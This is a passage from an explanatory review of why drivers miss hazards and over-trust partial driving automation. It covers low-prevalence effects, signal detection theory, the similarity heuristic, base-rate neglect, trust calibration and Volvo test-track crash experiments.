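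People missed 18% of the hazards when half of the clips contained one, and 40% when only 4% did. In a later experiment, new participants missed 37% when hazards appeared in 10% of clips and 57% when they appeared in 1%. Time spent watching can't easily explain the difference, because participants could take a break every 60 clips, and the researchers found much the same effect when they counted only the first 40 clips of the session in which hazards were common.

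People still missed more of the rare hazards when they had a chance to correct each answer, so they weren't just pressing the "no hazard" key out of habit. Warning them about the effect and urging them to look out for rare hazards made no significant difference. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, combined these results with danger ratings from 48 other drivers and found the effect even for hazards that people considered very dangerous.

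Drivers on real roads usually have more than a third of a second to look, so the 57% isn't an estimate of how many hazards they miss. The figure also comes from only 32 people who saw five hazards each. The effect disappeared when the researchers stopped telling participants after each clip whether they had been right. Real drivers do get some feedback, but mostly by discovering that they didn't need to brake. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that this could make them less likely to respond to a real hazard.

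### When missing most hazards is the best policy

In these experiments, when hazards became rare, people remained about as good at telling them from harmless scenes, but the amount of evidence they wanted before saying "hazard" changed. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell hazards apart from the evidence required to report one, and a small example shows how strongly rarity alone can affect the number of misses.

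Suppose a number *x* represents how dangerous the road looks to a driver at each moment. In harmless moments, *x* follows a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In hazardous moments, it follows the same curve centered on a higher number, *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"). The value of *d′* is the driver's sensitivity, and the larger it is, the easier it is to tell hazardous moments from harmless ones. The driver reacts whenever *x* is above a threshold *k*, called the criterion.

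The best criterion also depends on *p*, the share of moments that contain a hazard, on *M*, the cost of missing one, and on *F*, the cost of a false alarm. If correct decisions cost nothing, the driver should react whenever ignoring the impression has a higher expected cost than acting on it. For these bell curves, that gives

*k* = *d′*/2 + (1/*d′*) × ln[(1 − *p*)*F* / (*pM*)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. The driver then catches a share Φ(*d′* − *k*) of the hazards and raises a false alarm in a share Φ(−*k*) of harmless moments. Φ(*z*) means the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. With *d′* = 2, the results are as follows.

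| Share of moments with a hazard (*p*) | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm (*M*/*F*) | Best criterion (*k*) | Hazards caught | False alarms in harmless moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | 1 | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |

The driver is equally perceptive in every row. When hazards become rare and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a driver following the best policy will miss nine out of ten hazards. In 10,000 moments with 100 hazards, the strict criterion produces about 90 misses and 5 false alarms. Going back to the old criterion would reduce the misses to 16 but add nearly 1,600 false alarms.

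If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the greater harm exactly offsets the rarity of hazards, and the old criterion is best again. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the strict criterion now results in about 8,900 units and the lenient one in about 3,100. This is closer to driving, where a false alarm may mean easing off the accelerator for no reason and a miss may mean a crash. But as hazards become rarer, a miss has to be even more harmful, relative to a false alarm, for the same criterion to be best. If one moment in 100,000 contains a hazard, it has to be 99,999 times as harmful.

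People don't follow this formula exactly. In the experiment with hazards in 4% of clips, the participants' *d′* was about 2.5. Someone with that *d′* who only wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would have caught about half of the hazards, but the participants caught 60%. They were rather more cautious than minimizing mistakes requires, so their misses alone don't show that they had stopped paying attention.

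This also complicates the evidence on the vigilance decrement. In both Greenlee's follow-up and Mishler and Chen's experiment, drivers' criteria became stricter over time. Mishler and Chen take this as a sign of disengagement, but in both experiments hazards were more common in practice than in the main drive, so drivers may instead have learned to expect fewer. Mishler and Chen reply that the criterion shifted less in the group that answered general-knowledge questions, although that group saw just as many hazards.

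Sensitivity also fell in both experiments, meaning that drivers got worse at telling a dangerous car from a safe one. Learning how rare hazards are can't explain this decline.

### Tired or too trusting?

The participants in Greenlee's experiments had no reason to trust the automation with the dangerous cars, because spotting those cars was their job. They still missed more of them as the drive went on, so their vigilance declined without complacency. The woman who was looking at the hills while her car drifted towards the barrier was complacent, but she may have been only five minutes into her journey and alert enough to describe the hills in detail. An owner who distrusts the same car might watch it anxiously for an hour and then hit the same barrier because he is worn out.

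These problems should develop differently over time. Loss of vigilance builds up within a single drive, and rest at least partly reverses it. Complacency can build up over months of trouble-free use, and a break would give the driver no new reason to doubt the car. Misses that happen because failures are rare can occur from the start, even in a rested driver who distrusts the car.

These causes can reinforce each other. If the opportunity-cost account is right, a driver who trusts the car sees less value in watching it, and so may stop watching sooner on a long drive. After a single crash, investigators may know only that the driver was facing the road and did not react, which fits any of these explanations.

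## What is the similarity heuristic, and when does it mislead?

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that gives a quick answer where a full calculation would be slow or impossible. People using the similarity heuristic judge how probable something is by asking an easier question, what it looks like. Psychologists have mostly studied it outside driving, using personality sketches, coloured rectangles and general-knowledge questions.

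### Two meanings of the term

In a loose sense, people use the similarity heuristic whenever they expect a situation to turn out as similar ones did. In *The Similarity Heuristic*, Read and Grushka-Cockayne use the term more strictly, to mean choosing the hypothesis that the evidence most resembles.

Suppose a doctor sees a child with a rash. If she expects the child to get better within a week because she remembers that children with similar rashes did, she is using the heuristic in the loose sense. If she concludes that the rash is measles because it looks more like measles than like an allergy, she is using it in the strict sense.

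Recalling past cases and comparing a child with a typical case can lead to different answers. Say she has seen 100 children with rashes, of whom 10 had measles and 90 had an allergy. Spots like this child's appeared in 8 of the measles cases and 18 of the allergy cases. If she could recall all 26 of those children, she would find that most had an allergy. Counting memories reflects how common each illness is, because she has seen more cases of the more common one. But comparing this child with her idea of a typical measles case and a typical allergy case ignores how common each is. It favors measles, because 80% of measles cases look like this and only 20% of allergy cases do.

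Nobody recalls every case. One frightening case of measles may come to mind more easily than ten ordinary cases of allergy. People can also recall only the cases they happen to have met, so a driver who has only ever switched the automation on in good weather has no bad-weather cases to compare with.

### What makes two things similar?

The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed an influential answer in 1977, the contrast model. Many earlier theories had treated similarity as closeness between points in a space. Tversky treated each thing as a set of features. Two things are more alike the more features they share, and less alike the more features only one of them has:

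*s*(*a*, *b*) = θ*f*(*A* ∩ *B*) − α*f*(*A* − *B*) − β*f*(*B* − *A*)

Here *A* is the set of features of *a*, and *B* is the set of features of *b*. *A* ∩ *B* is the set of features they share, *A* − *B* those that only *a* has, and *B* − *A* those that only *b* has. The function *f* measures how much a set of features stands out, and θ, α and β are weights.

Is a whale more like a typical fish or a typical land mammal? In this example, θ is 1, and α and β are both ½.

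| | Whale and fish | Whale and land mammal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | Lives in water, has fins, streamlined | Breathes air, suckles its young |
| Only the whale | Breathes air, suckles its young | Lives in water, has fins, streamlined |
| Only the other animal | Gills, scales, lays eggs | Legs, fur |
| Similarity if every feature counts as 1 | 3 − 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.5 |
| Similarity if breathing air and suckling count as 3 each | 3 − 3 − 1.5 = −1.5 | 6 − 1.5 − 1 = 3.5 |

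If all the features have equal weight, the whale is more like a fish, which is how it might look to someone on a boat. A zoologist gives breathing and suckling more weight and gets the opposite answer from the same list. Whoever uses the formula has to decide which features to list and how much each should count.

The weights α and β can also differ, which makes similarity depend on the direction of the comparison. Tversky found that people thought North Korea was more like China than China was like North Korea. If the features of the first item in the comparison count for more (α larger than β), the many things people know about China alone lower the similarity more when China comes first. Distance is the same in both directions, so a purely spatial theory has trouble explaining this result.

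### Engineers and lawyers

In *Judgment under uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued that people often judge the probability that something belongs to a class by how closely it resembles that class, which they called the representativeness heuristic. It is slightly broader than the similarity heuristic because it also covers whether a result looks like the product of the process behind it. For example, people think a fair coin is more likely to give heads-tails-heads-tails-tails-heads than three heads followed by three tails, although the two sequences are equally likely.

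In their best-known test, people read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 professionals. Some participants learned that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others learned the reverse. All of them then judged how likely each sketch was to describe an engineer.

These proportions are the base rates, meaning how common each profession is before anyone reads a sketch. For any sketch, the odds that it describes an engineer should be about 5.4 times as high in the first group, since 70/30 divided by 30/70 is 5.44, but the two groups gave essentially the same answers.

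They understood the proportions, because they correctly answered 70% or 30% when asked about someone with no sketch. But the experimenters also wrote a sketch meant to be useless, about a married man of 30 called Dick who was able, motivated and popular with colleagues. Both groups gave Dick a 50% chance of being an engineer. This is what the heuristic predicts, because Dick resembles both types equally well.

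### When does ignoring base rates matter?

Bayes' theorem shows how much difference base rates should make. For two hypotheses, *H*₁ and *H*₂, and some evidence *E*, it can take this form:

*P*(*H*₁ | *E*) / *P*(*H*₂ | *E*) = [*P*(*H*₁) / *P*(*H*₂)] × [*P*(*E* | *H*₁) / *P*(*E* | *H*₂)]

The left side is the odds on *H*₁ after seeing the evidence. The first bracket is the odds before seeing it, which come from the base rates. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the evidence is under *H*₁ as under *H*₂.

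Suppose resemblance follows the likelihoods, so that a rash looks more like whichever illness produces it more often. The similarity heuristic then picks *H*₁ whenever the likelihood ratio is above 1, but by Bayes' theorem *H*₁ is more probable only when the prior odds times that ratio is above 1. The heuristic therefore picks the less probable hypothesis when the evidence favours that hypothesis but the base rates favour the other more strongly. For the doctor, the odds of measles are 10/90 × 80/20, or 4 to 9, which is a 31% chance (8 children out of 26).

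The table gives the chance of measles for other base rates. The last column assumes stronger evidence, such as the white spots inside the cheeks that often come with measles.

| Share of rashes that are measles | Evidence 4 times as common in measles | Evidence 100 times as common in measles |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 99% |
| 30% | 63% | 98% |
| 10% | 31% | 92% |
| 1% | 4% | 50% |

Someone using the heuristic would diagnose measles in every row. With the weaker evidence, this is the wrong choice once fewer than a fifth of rashes are measles, but with the stronger evidence it remains the better choice until measles accounts for about one rash in 100.

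Even when the heuristic picks the right hypothesis, it can make someone too confident. In the 30% row, measles is the better guess, but a doctor who ignores the base rate will feel 80% sure when she should feel 63% sure. The engineers-and-lawyers experiment tested this kind of error by having participants estimate probabilities. With a 70–30 split, someone who ignored the base rates would often still pick the right profession.

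The heuristic also leaves out what is at stake. A 31% chance of measles is probably enough reason to keep the child out of a crowded waiting room, even though an allergy is more likely. Similarly, a driver's best threshold for reacting to a hazard depends on the stakes.

Read and Grushka-Cockayne give two bird examples that fit opposite corners of the table. In one, a blurred film shows a woodpecker for four seconds. It might be an ivory-billed woodpecker, last definitely seen in 1944, or a pileated woodpecker, which is common and looks almost the same. The base rates should be enough to conclude that it is a pileated woodpecker, yet even sceptics argued mostly about details such as the bird's size and wing pattern. In the other, someone walking far from water sees a huge white bird with webbed feet and a long curved neck. Swans almost never turn up in such places, but no crow looks anything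 like this, so the walker can safely conclude it is a swan.

Read and Grushka-Cockayne suggest that most everyday cases are like the swan. They may be right, but they don't count such cases. A fair test would need a representative sample of the judgments people actually make and the right answer to each.

### Testing the heuristic with coloured rectangles

They ran such a test in a small artificial world. In their model of the heuristic, a person judges how similar the evidence is to each hypothesis and picks the most similar one, choosing at random if there is a tie. The heuristic's accuracy is the average probability that the chosen hypothesis is correct, with each possible piece of evidence weighted by how often it occurs.

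They first worked this out for someone who draws five balls from one of two urns and has to name the urn. They used likelihood as a stand-in for similarity, so the heuristic picks the urn more likely to produce the balls drawn. If one urn is 90% red and the other 10% red, the heuristic is right 99% of the time, whatever the base rates. If the urns are 60% and 40% red, it is right only 68% of the time. If the balls come from one of those last two urns in 95% of cases, Bayes' rule is right 95% of the time, because it names that urn whatever balls are drawn.

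In the experiment, a computer generated pairs of populations, each with 100 rectangles in three colours. It simulated a die roll to choose one population from each pair, with one of the two having a five-in-six chance of being chosen, and drew a sample of 25 rectangles from it. The 160 participants, all from the London School of Economics, each saw 30 of the 120 sets, each set being a pair of populations and a sample. Half of the participants judged which population the sample was more similar to. The other half guessed which population it came from, and half of this second group knew the odds of the die roll.

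| Method of choosing | Correct population |
|---|---|
| One person's similarity rating | 86% |
| The average of 20 people's ratings | 92% |
| The likelihoods, ignoring the die | 94% |
| Bayes' rule, using the die | 97% |

In 86% of cases, one person's rating also matched the population that was more probable by Bayes' rule. This differs slightly from finding the true source, because the more probable population is sometimes not the true source.

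The table suggests where the errors came from. Individuals fell 11 percentage points short of Bayes' rule. Averaging their ratings recovered six of those points, so erratic individual ratings caused much of the shortfall. The difference between average similarity and the likelihoods accounted for another two points, and ignoring the base rates accounted for the remaining three. Ignoring base rates of five to one did little harm here because a sample of 25 usually looked much more like one population than the other.

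Read and Grushka-Cockayne compare the 86% with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. That comparison is fair for guessers who didn't know about the die, but someone who did know could have ignored the rectangles, named the favoured population every time, and been right about 83% of the time. The guessers who knew the odds were right 86.3% of the time, against 86.1% for those who didn't. Knowing the odds made them slightly more accurate when the favoured population was the source (90% against 87%) and less accurate when it wasn't (74% against 82%). They gave the die about as much weight when the sample clearly matched one population as when it matched both equally well, even though the die would have helped most in the second case.

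The average similarity ratings predicted 89% of the guesses made without knowledge of the die and 86% of those made with it. Different people had made the ratings, so the guessers weren't just trying to be consistent with their own earlier answers. Similarity still predicted guesses to some extent after accounting for the likelihoods and the base rates.

Response times were also consistent with the heuristic. All four groups typically took about six seconds to respond. Sets that took longer to rate for similarity also took longer to guess about, and people guessed most slowly when the sample looked equally like both populations. This is good evidence that rating and guessing involve similar work, but weaker evidence for the heuristic, because almost any method of weighing two options, including one that uses the likelihoods, should take longer when the options are close.

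### Reason's fallible machine

The participants in that experiment had both hypotheses in front of them. A person at work often has to get the possible explanations from memory, and may not notice that there was more than one. The psychologist James Reason dealt with this problem in his book *Human Error* (1990). He asked what sort of information-handling device would be right most of the time and still make the occasional mistakes that people make, and he sketched one, which he called the fallible machine. Grant (1997), in *Cognitive Architecture for Modelling Human Error in Complex Dynamic Tasks*, describes how it works:

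1. The senses and long-term memory both feed into a peripheral working memory, which holds material that might be relevant.
2. Some of this material passes into a focal working memory. This is where deliberate thinking happens, and it can handle only a little at a time.
3. Long-term memory consists of separate units of knowledge, including facts and routines. Each has a level of activation. When that level passes a threshold, the unit either triggers an action or sends its contents to the peripheral working memory.
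4. The present cues activate the units whose features match them. Reason called this similarity matching. A partial match is enough.
5. If several units partly match, the one that the person has met most often wins. Reason called this frequency gambling.

People can also search for an answer by reasoning deliberately in focal working memory, but this is slow. Reason argued that when the cues don't fully specify what to do, people "default to contextually appropriate, high-frequency responses".

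This is why the model predicts errors that take familiar forms. Any response it produces was already in memory, fits roughly the right context and has usually been right before. A mistake therefore tends to look like the correct response to a more common situation. Reason's later chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* gives a playground example. Someone is asked a series of questions whose answers are oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke, and then has to name the white of an egg. Most people say "yolk". The word partly matches the cues, since a yolk is part of an egg and the word rhymes with the earlier answers, and people use it far more often than "albumin". The same chapter describes train drivers who occasionally see a red signal as green because it has always been green at that spot.

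Frequency gambling in the fallible machine relies on how often a person has encountered something. In the engineers-and-lawyers experiment, participants ignored base rates that the experimenters had told them, so the result need not contradict frequency gambling. Relying on resemblance and gambling on frequency can cause opposite errors. A doctor who relies only on resemblance will diagnose measles too often, while one who gambles on frequency may mistake a real case of measles for another allergy.

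Frequency gambling can also be sensible. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, the more common one is more probable by Bayes' theorem. The gamble goes wrong when the person has missed a cue that would have separated the two, or when what was common in the past is not common here.

Reason's colleague Philip Marsden programmed part of the model, and its mistakes on general-knowledge questions matched people's well. In *A cognitive model in a blackboard architecture*, Cacciabue, Decortis and colleagues describe COSIMO, a more ambitious simulation of an operator controlling a complex environment. COSIMO scores each possible diagnosis by similarity matching and frequency gambling, then carries out the actions stored with the highest-scoring one. To imitate an operator who clings to a mistaken diagnosis, its designers gave frequency more weight and raised the threshold for evaluating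 hypotheses. To imitate one who can no longer think clearly, perhaps from acute stress, they also made it respond more to conspicuous signals and less to important ones.

This shows that the same mechanisms can produce both good and bad performance. But the designers chose these settings to reproduce errors they already knew about. Grant argues that the model still needs an account of what would make the settings change. Otherwise, researchers can use it to describe an operator's mistake afterwards without having predicted it. Reason himself admitted that his design "dodges many crucial issues and skates over others".

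### Bad judgment or good shortcut?

Tversky and Kahneman wrote that heuristics are generally useful but sometimes lead to severe errors. Critics thought the research had come to focus too much on the errors. In a history of the dispute, the psychologist Craig McKenzie repeats the complaint that their 1974 article gives many examples of heuristics failing and none of heuristics working. He also notes that researchers cited studies of poor judgment more often than studies of good judgment. Kahneman and Tversky replied that errors can show how normal thinking works, much as optical illusions show how vision works. They conceded, though, that errors had become a large part of the message as well as a method of study.

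The opposing school asks how well simple rules do in the environments where people use them. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, object to theories that assume people have unlimited knowledge and time. Read and Grushka-Cockayne make a similar case by counting mental steps. Their heuristic takes three steps (two judgments of similarity and a comparison), while Bayes' rule takes seven. The count slightly understates the work the heuristic requires, since it treats a judgment of similarity as a single step, and comparing even a whale with a fish involved eight features.

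Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers choose their test cases. In 1974 Maya Bar-Hillel showed people sets of three bar charts, one for a sample and two for populations, and asked which population the sample was more likely to have come from. She designed the charts so that the population that looked more like the sample was usually the less probable source. Choosing by similarity gave the right answer only about 10% of the time, compared with 92% for the averaged similarity ratings of the rectangles. Yet similarity predicted most people's choice in 24 of Bar-Hillel's 28 sets and 114 of the 120 sets of rectangles, so people seem to have judged in much the same way in both experiments. Read and Grushka-Cockayne calculate that only 0.3% of possible sets have the properties Bar-Hillel chose.

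Her experiment separated similarity from probability, so it was a good way to find out whether people use similarity. It was not designed to measure how often the heuristic fails in ordinary life. The rectangles don't show this either, because the 92% depends on how the computer generated the populations, and nobody knows whether real choices are usually that clear.

Researchers also dispute whether people who seem to ignore base rates are making a mistake. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness to a night-time accident says the cab involved was blue, and tests show that he names each colour correctly 80% of the time. Most people put the chance that the cab was blue at about 80%, while Bayes' theorem gives 41%. But Michael Birnbaum pointed out that this calculation assumes the witness behaves in the street as he did in the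 test, where the two colours were equally common. If he knows that blue cabs are rare and calls a cab blue only when he is fairly sure, his report is stronger evidence. On Birnbaum's figures, the probability is then close to the 80% that most people gave.

That objection is weaker for the engineers and lawyers problem, where nobody had filtered the evidence and participants knew the make-up of the group. People also neglect base rates in the cab problem, which involves no resemblance between a case and a type, so neglect alone doesn't prove that they used the similarity heuristic.

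### Similar in what respect?

A more basic objection is that "similar" means very little until we specify which features matter. Rhubarb is like celery in shape but more like an apple as a dessert. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that any two things share countless properties, so similarity alone explains almost nothing. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner made a related argument in 1993, that the explanation should come from whatever limits the features people compare rather than from a general principle of similarity. If a psychologist can pick the features after seeing what someone did, almost any choice will look like a use of the similarity heuristic.

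Read and Grushka-Cockayne accept that similarity depends on context, but reply that people still agree about how similar things are. In their experiment, two people's ratings of the same sets typically correlated at 0.7 to 0.8, where 1 means perfect agreement. Some people knew they were looking at populations and a sample, and others didn't, but the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.95.

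This answers the worry that similarity judgments are arbitrary, at least for coloured rectangles. But the rectangles differed only in how many there were of each colour, so people had little else to compare. People may agree much less when they have to pick out the relevant features themselves, and experts may pick different features from beginners.

In *The rules versus similarity distinction*, Pothos treats following a rule as judging similarity by only one or a few of an object's properties. A zoologist who classes anything that suckles its young as a mammal in effect gives every other feature zero weight. She can ignore a whale's fins because biologists already know which features go together.

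Someone judging whether a car can steer itself down an unfamiliar road might compare the traffic, the weather or the lane markings with those of roads she knows, and each comparison could give a different answer. To test the heuristic properly, researchers would therefore need to find out beforehand which features people compare, and then check whether those features predict the outcome.

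## Why do drivers trust automation in situations it cannot handle?

A driver approaching roadworks can't look up the chance that her car will handle them. She knows how the car has behaved so far, the system's name in the brochure and what the road ahead looks like. She probably trusts the car to some degree without calculating anything from this.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. In their model, a driver's beliefs about the car shape her trust, and her trust shapes her intention to rely on the car, which leads to reliance if nothing gets in the way. A driver who trusts the car completely may still steer it herself if switching the system on is too much trouble.

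### Trusting the right amount in the right place

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. A driver's trust can be well calibrated on average and still be far too high in the situations the automation cannot handle.

Suppose a car handles 99.9% of clear motorway stretches, 90% of stretches in heavy rain and 50% of roadworks, and that these make up 90%, 9% and 1% of someone's driving. Overall, it handles 98.5% of stretches. A driver who expects that rate everywhere is right about the average and slightly too suspicious on clear motorways, but in roadworks she expects the car to fail on one stretch in 67 when it will fail on one in two.

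In Lee and See's terms, her trust has poor resolution, because it changes little or not at all even when what the car can do changes a lot. It also has low temporal specificity, meaning that it doesn't rise and fall as the situation changes. Functional specificity is the degree to which a driver's trust in each part of a system depends on what that part can do. It is low when a driver trusts the steering because the cruise control works well.

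A questionnaire that asks how much a driver trusts the car would miss all this. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on AI systems that explain their decisions, criticizes much of the research for still measuring trust with a single overall rating. Trust can also match a car's ability by luck. Under a stricter definition in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), trust is calibrated only if the system's trustworthiness *causes* it. Someone who trusts a car because of its brand may happen to trust it the right amount, but she won't trust it less after a software update makes it worse.

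### Names, sales talk and first impressions

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into three kinds: what the automation has done (performance), how it works (process) and what its designers built it for (purpose). Trust between people often starts with performance and ends in something like faith, but trust in machines can develop in the reverse order. Operators who had read a description of an automatic system's purpose trusted that purpose before they had seen much of the system's performance.

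A product name is a very short description of a system's purpose. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers about five Level 2 systems. Interviewers gave the system's name but not the car's brand. According to Ratchet+Wrench's *IIHS Report*, 48% of people asked about Tesla's "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other systems. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* adds that 6% thought a nap would be fine with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

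The names led people both to overestimate and to underestimate what the systems could do, since one of the other four, Cadillac's Super Cruise, does allow hands-free driving on suitable motorways. But many people must have known "Autopilot" from the news, so the survey can't fully separate the effect of the word from that of Tesla's reputation.

Singer, Tefft and colleagues (2024), in *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System*, studied branding and training materials and also let people drive the car. Training that stressed what the system could do and played down its limits made people overconfident, even when the technical information was accurate. Most of the differences between groups remained after the drive, but the mode of training affected what people expected about collision avoidance only before it.

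One reason experience doesn't correct a mistaken first impression is that people tend to leave early impressions unexamined, a habit Ellen Langer called premature cognitive commitment. A buyer who hears in the showroom that the car "basically drives itself" has no reason to question the claim then, and may not think to question it on a dark road six months later.

MITRE's *Lessons Lost Nothing Can Go Wrong Automation Induced Complacency* (2021) recounts that Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tied Langer's idea to a 20-item questionnaire that measures a person's potential for complacency. The questionnaire doesn't reliably identify who will supervise a car badly. Prinzel found that high scorers were worse at monitoring, but Lee and See cite an experiment with steady automation in which high scorers caught 53.4% of the failures and low scorers only 18.7%. Langer's idea may still be right about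 how people form impressions of a car.

Owners also learn the limits slowly. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022) followed new owners of cars with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front. After six months, their knowledge of the system had improved only somewhat. They may have read about its limits in the manual but rarely encountered them on the road, so nothing reminded them.

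Drivers' understanding of a system seems to affect how well they supervise it. In a simulator experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Drivers Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies*, drivers who were given a strong understanding of adaptive cruise control responded faster than those given a weak one when the system failed to react to something ahead.

### Three hundred drives without a failure

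An owner might use partial automation on 300 drives without a failure. If every drive has the same chance of failure, *p*, and the drives are independent, the chance of 300 clean drives is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.01. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore still about 1 in 100 drives, or about one failure every seven weeks for someone who drives twice a day.

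That bound applies only to the mix of situations the driver has met. The bound for any particular situation depends on how often she has met that situation.

| Times the car has met the situation without failing | 95% upper bound on its failure rate there |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

If none of the 300 drives included a stopped vehicle at night, the top row applies to her for that case. A stopped vehicle is a realistic example because partly automated cars have hit them.

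A driver may not remember whether she has ever met a stopped vehicle at night, and without that memory, her record of clean drives is weak evidence that the car can cope with one. Suppose she meets one on 1 drive in 1,000, and the car never detects it but makes no other mistakes. She would still have a 74% chance of 300 clean drives, compared with 100% in a car that could always cope. By Bayes' theorem, the clean record multiplies the odds that the car can cope by only 1.35, so if she first thought the probability was 50%, she should raise it to 57%. Her own good driving may weaken the evidence further, because if she brakes whenever she sees stopped traffic, she never finds out what the car would have done.

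To her, though, the road at night looks like the road she has driven 300 times, so the similarity heuristic might add to her trust in the automation. She would think "it has always worked" because of frequency and "this is the same kind of road" because of similarity. The frequency gambling and similarity matching in James Reason's fallible machine would produce both thoughts. She is right that it has always worked, and right that the tarmac and lane markings, which she can see, are the same kind. But the car's sensors now have to deal with something they have never dealt with on her drives.

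A driver who trusts the steering is right to extend some of that trust to obstacle detection, because engineers who made the steering reliable may well have taken care over detecting obstacles too. But she can't tell from 300 trouble-free drives how closely the reliability of the two is related.

### Does trust follow similarity?

*Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018) tested part of this with 32 people. In one half of the study, a real robot picked up household objects or navigated a room. In the other, participants sat in a virtual self-driving car that parked itself or handled merges, junctions and roundabouts.

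Participants first sorted the twelve tasks in each half by category and difficulty, so the researchers knew before the test which tasks people saw as alike. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the robot to do three tasks, watched it succeed or fail at two others, and rated the first three again.

Trust spread mostly to similar tasks, though some spread between categories. People's trust in the household robot to do a new task differed from their trust in it to do the task they had watched by an average of 0.28 points if the two tasks were in the same category, and 1.78 points if they weren't. One participant trusted the robot with a can of chips because the can was shaped like the bottle of soda the robot had already picked up. The driving results showed the same pattern.

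Perceived difficulty also affected trust. After people watched the virtual car succeed, their trust differed by 1.25 points for tasks they thought easier and by 2.43 points for tasks they thought harder. This is mildly reassuring because it means people don't assume that a car that can merge onto an empty road can also merge into traffic. But they can adjust for difficulty only when the harder task looks harder, and a dark road with a stopped vehicle on it may not look harder.

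The researchers also built a mathematical model in which the similarity between two tasks, *x* and *x*′, is

*k*(*x*, *x*′) = exp[−(*x* − *x*′)ᵀ**M**(*x* − *x*′)]

Here *x* and *x*′ are lists of numbers describing the two tasks, and **M** sets how much each difference counts. The result, *k*, is 1 for identical tasks and approaches 0 for very different ones. When *k* is higher, a success or failure at one task changes trust in the other more. Unlike Tversky's contrast model, this formula gives the same value whichever task comes first, so Soh and colleagues had to add people's prior sense of difficulty to explain why trust spreads more readily to easier tasks.

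In a simplified version of the model, each drive gives the owner a noisy score instead of a success or failure, and the noise is as large as her initial uncertainty. After *n* drives on one kind of road, her trust in the car on another kind rises by *k* × *n*/(*n* + 1) of the average score. The fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) is 0.75 after three drives and 0.997 after her 300 clean drives, so further drives add almost nothing, and how much trust carries over depends almost entirely on *k*. If she thinks the road at night is 0.9 similar to the road by day, about 90% of her trust carries over. An engineer who knows the sensors might put the similarity at 0.1. Even if both update their beliefs perfectly, the owner will overtrust the car because she misjudged how alike the roads are.

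This is good evidence that similarity affects what people *say* they trust a machine to do, but nobody in the study supervised anything, so it doesn't show that similarity makes people stop watching. Participants saw only two demonstrations, and parking and roundabouts differ much more obviously than two stretches of motorway do. The experiment also didn't test whether participants were wrong to extend their trust from one situation to another.

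Related experiments have tested whether *distrust* spreads. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* describes a theory that people treat several automated aids as one, so a bad aid damages trust in the others. Its participants watched eight gauges, each with its own aid. In another experiment, people supervised three automated tasks that looked different and did different jobs. When one became less reliable, they lost trust only in that one. Both experiments fit the idea that trust spreads between things that look alike, but the tasks differed in more than appearance.

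Lopez (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, asks whether a driver who loses trust in adaptive cruise control also loses trust in the car's other systems, and calls this unresolved. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, raises a newer version of this question for cars that can talk. Good advice about routes might make people trust the car's driving, because both come through the same voice, but Feng treats this as a possibility to investigate.

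None of these experiments tested whether drivers' judgements of how similar two roads were predicted when they stopped supervising. So the link between similarity and overtrust is well supported for ratings of trust, but still mostly an inference for behaviour on the road.

### Watching the obstacle and hitting it

In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars published three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, all Volvo employees whose jobs did not involve automated driving. Each supervised a car that steered itself almost perfectly while following another car at about 70 kilometres an hour. After half an hour, the car in front swerved around an object in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, leaving the driver about three seconds to react. Drivers could also see the object briefly from a bend, 14 seconds before they reached it.

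The first 30 drivers received only vague instructions, which described the car as able to drive itself for the whole trip. Their car braked on its own. One driver was asleep, and six steered away from the object, only one of them before the car braked.

For the other 76 drivers, the car did not brake. They also had much more help.

| | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's duties | Half an hour of training, which said that the car would not detect objects on the road |
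| Reminders | To look at the road | To look at the road; for half the drivers, also to hold the wheel |
| Drivers who crashed | 5 of 16 | 16 of 60 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed. As intended, the reminders got drivers to look at the road more, and those with the extra reminder mostly held the wheel. But 9 of the 30 drivers with the extra reminder crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 without it, and seven of those nine had their hands on the wheel just before the crash.

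Inattention alone can't explain why drivers fail to intervene. All five drivers who crashed in the second experiment had their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds. One had been about to steer but didn't, expecting the car to do it. In the third experiment, 11 of the 16 who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Drivers who crashed in the last two experiments rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, against 3.8 for those who didn't.

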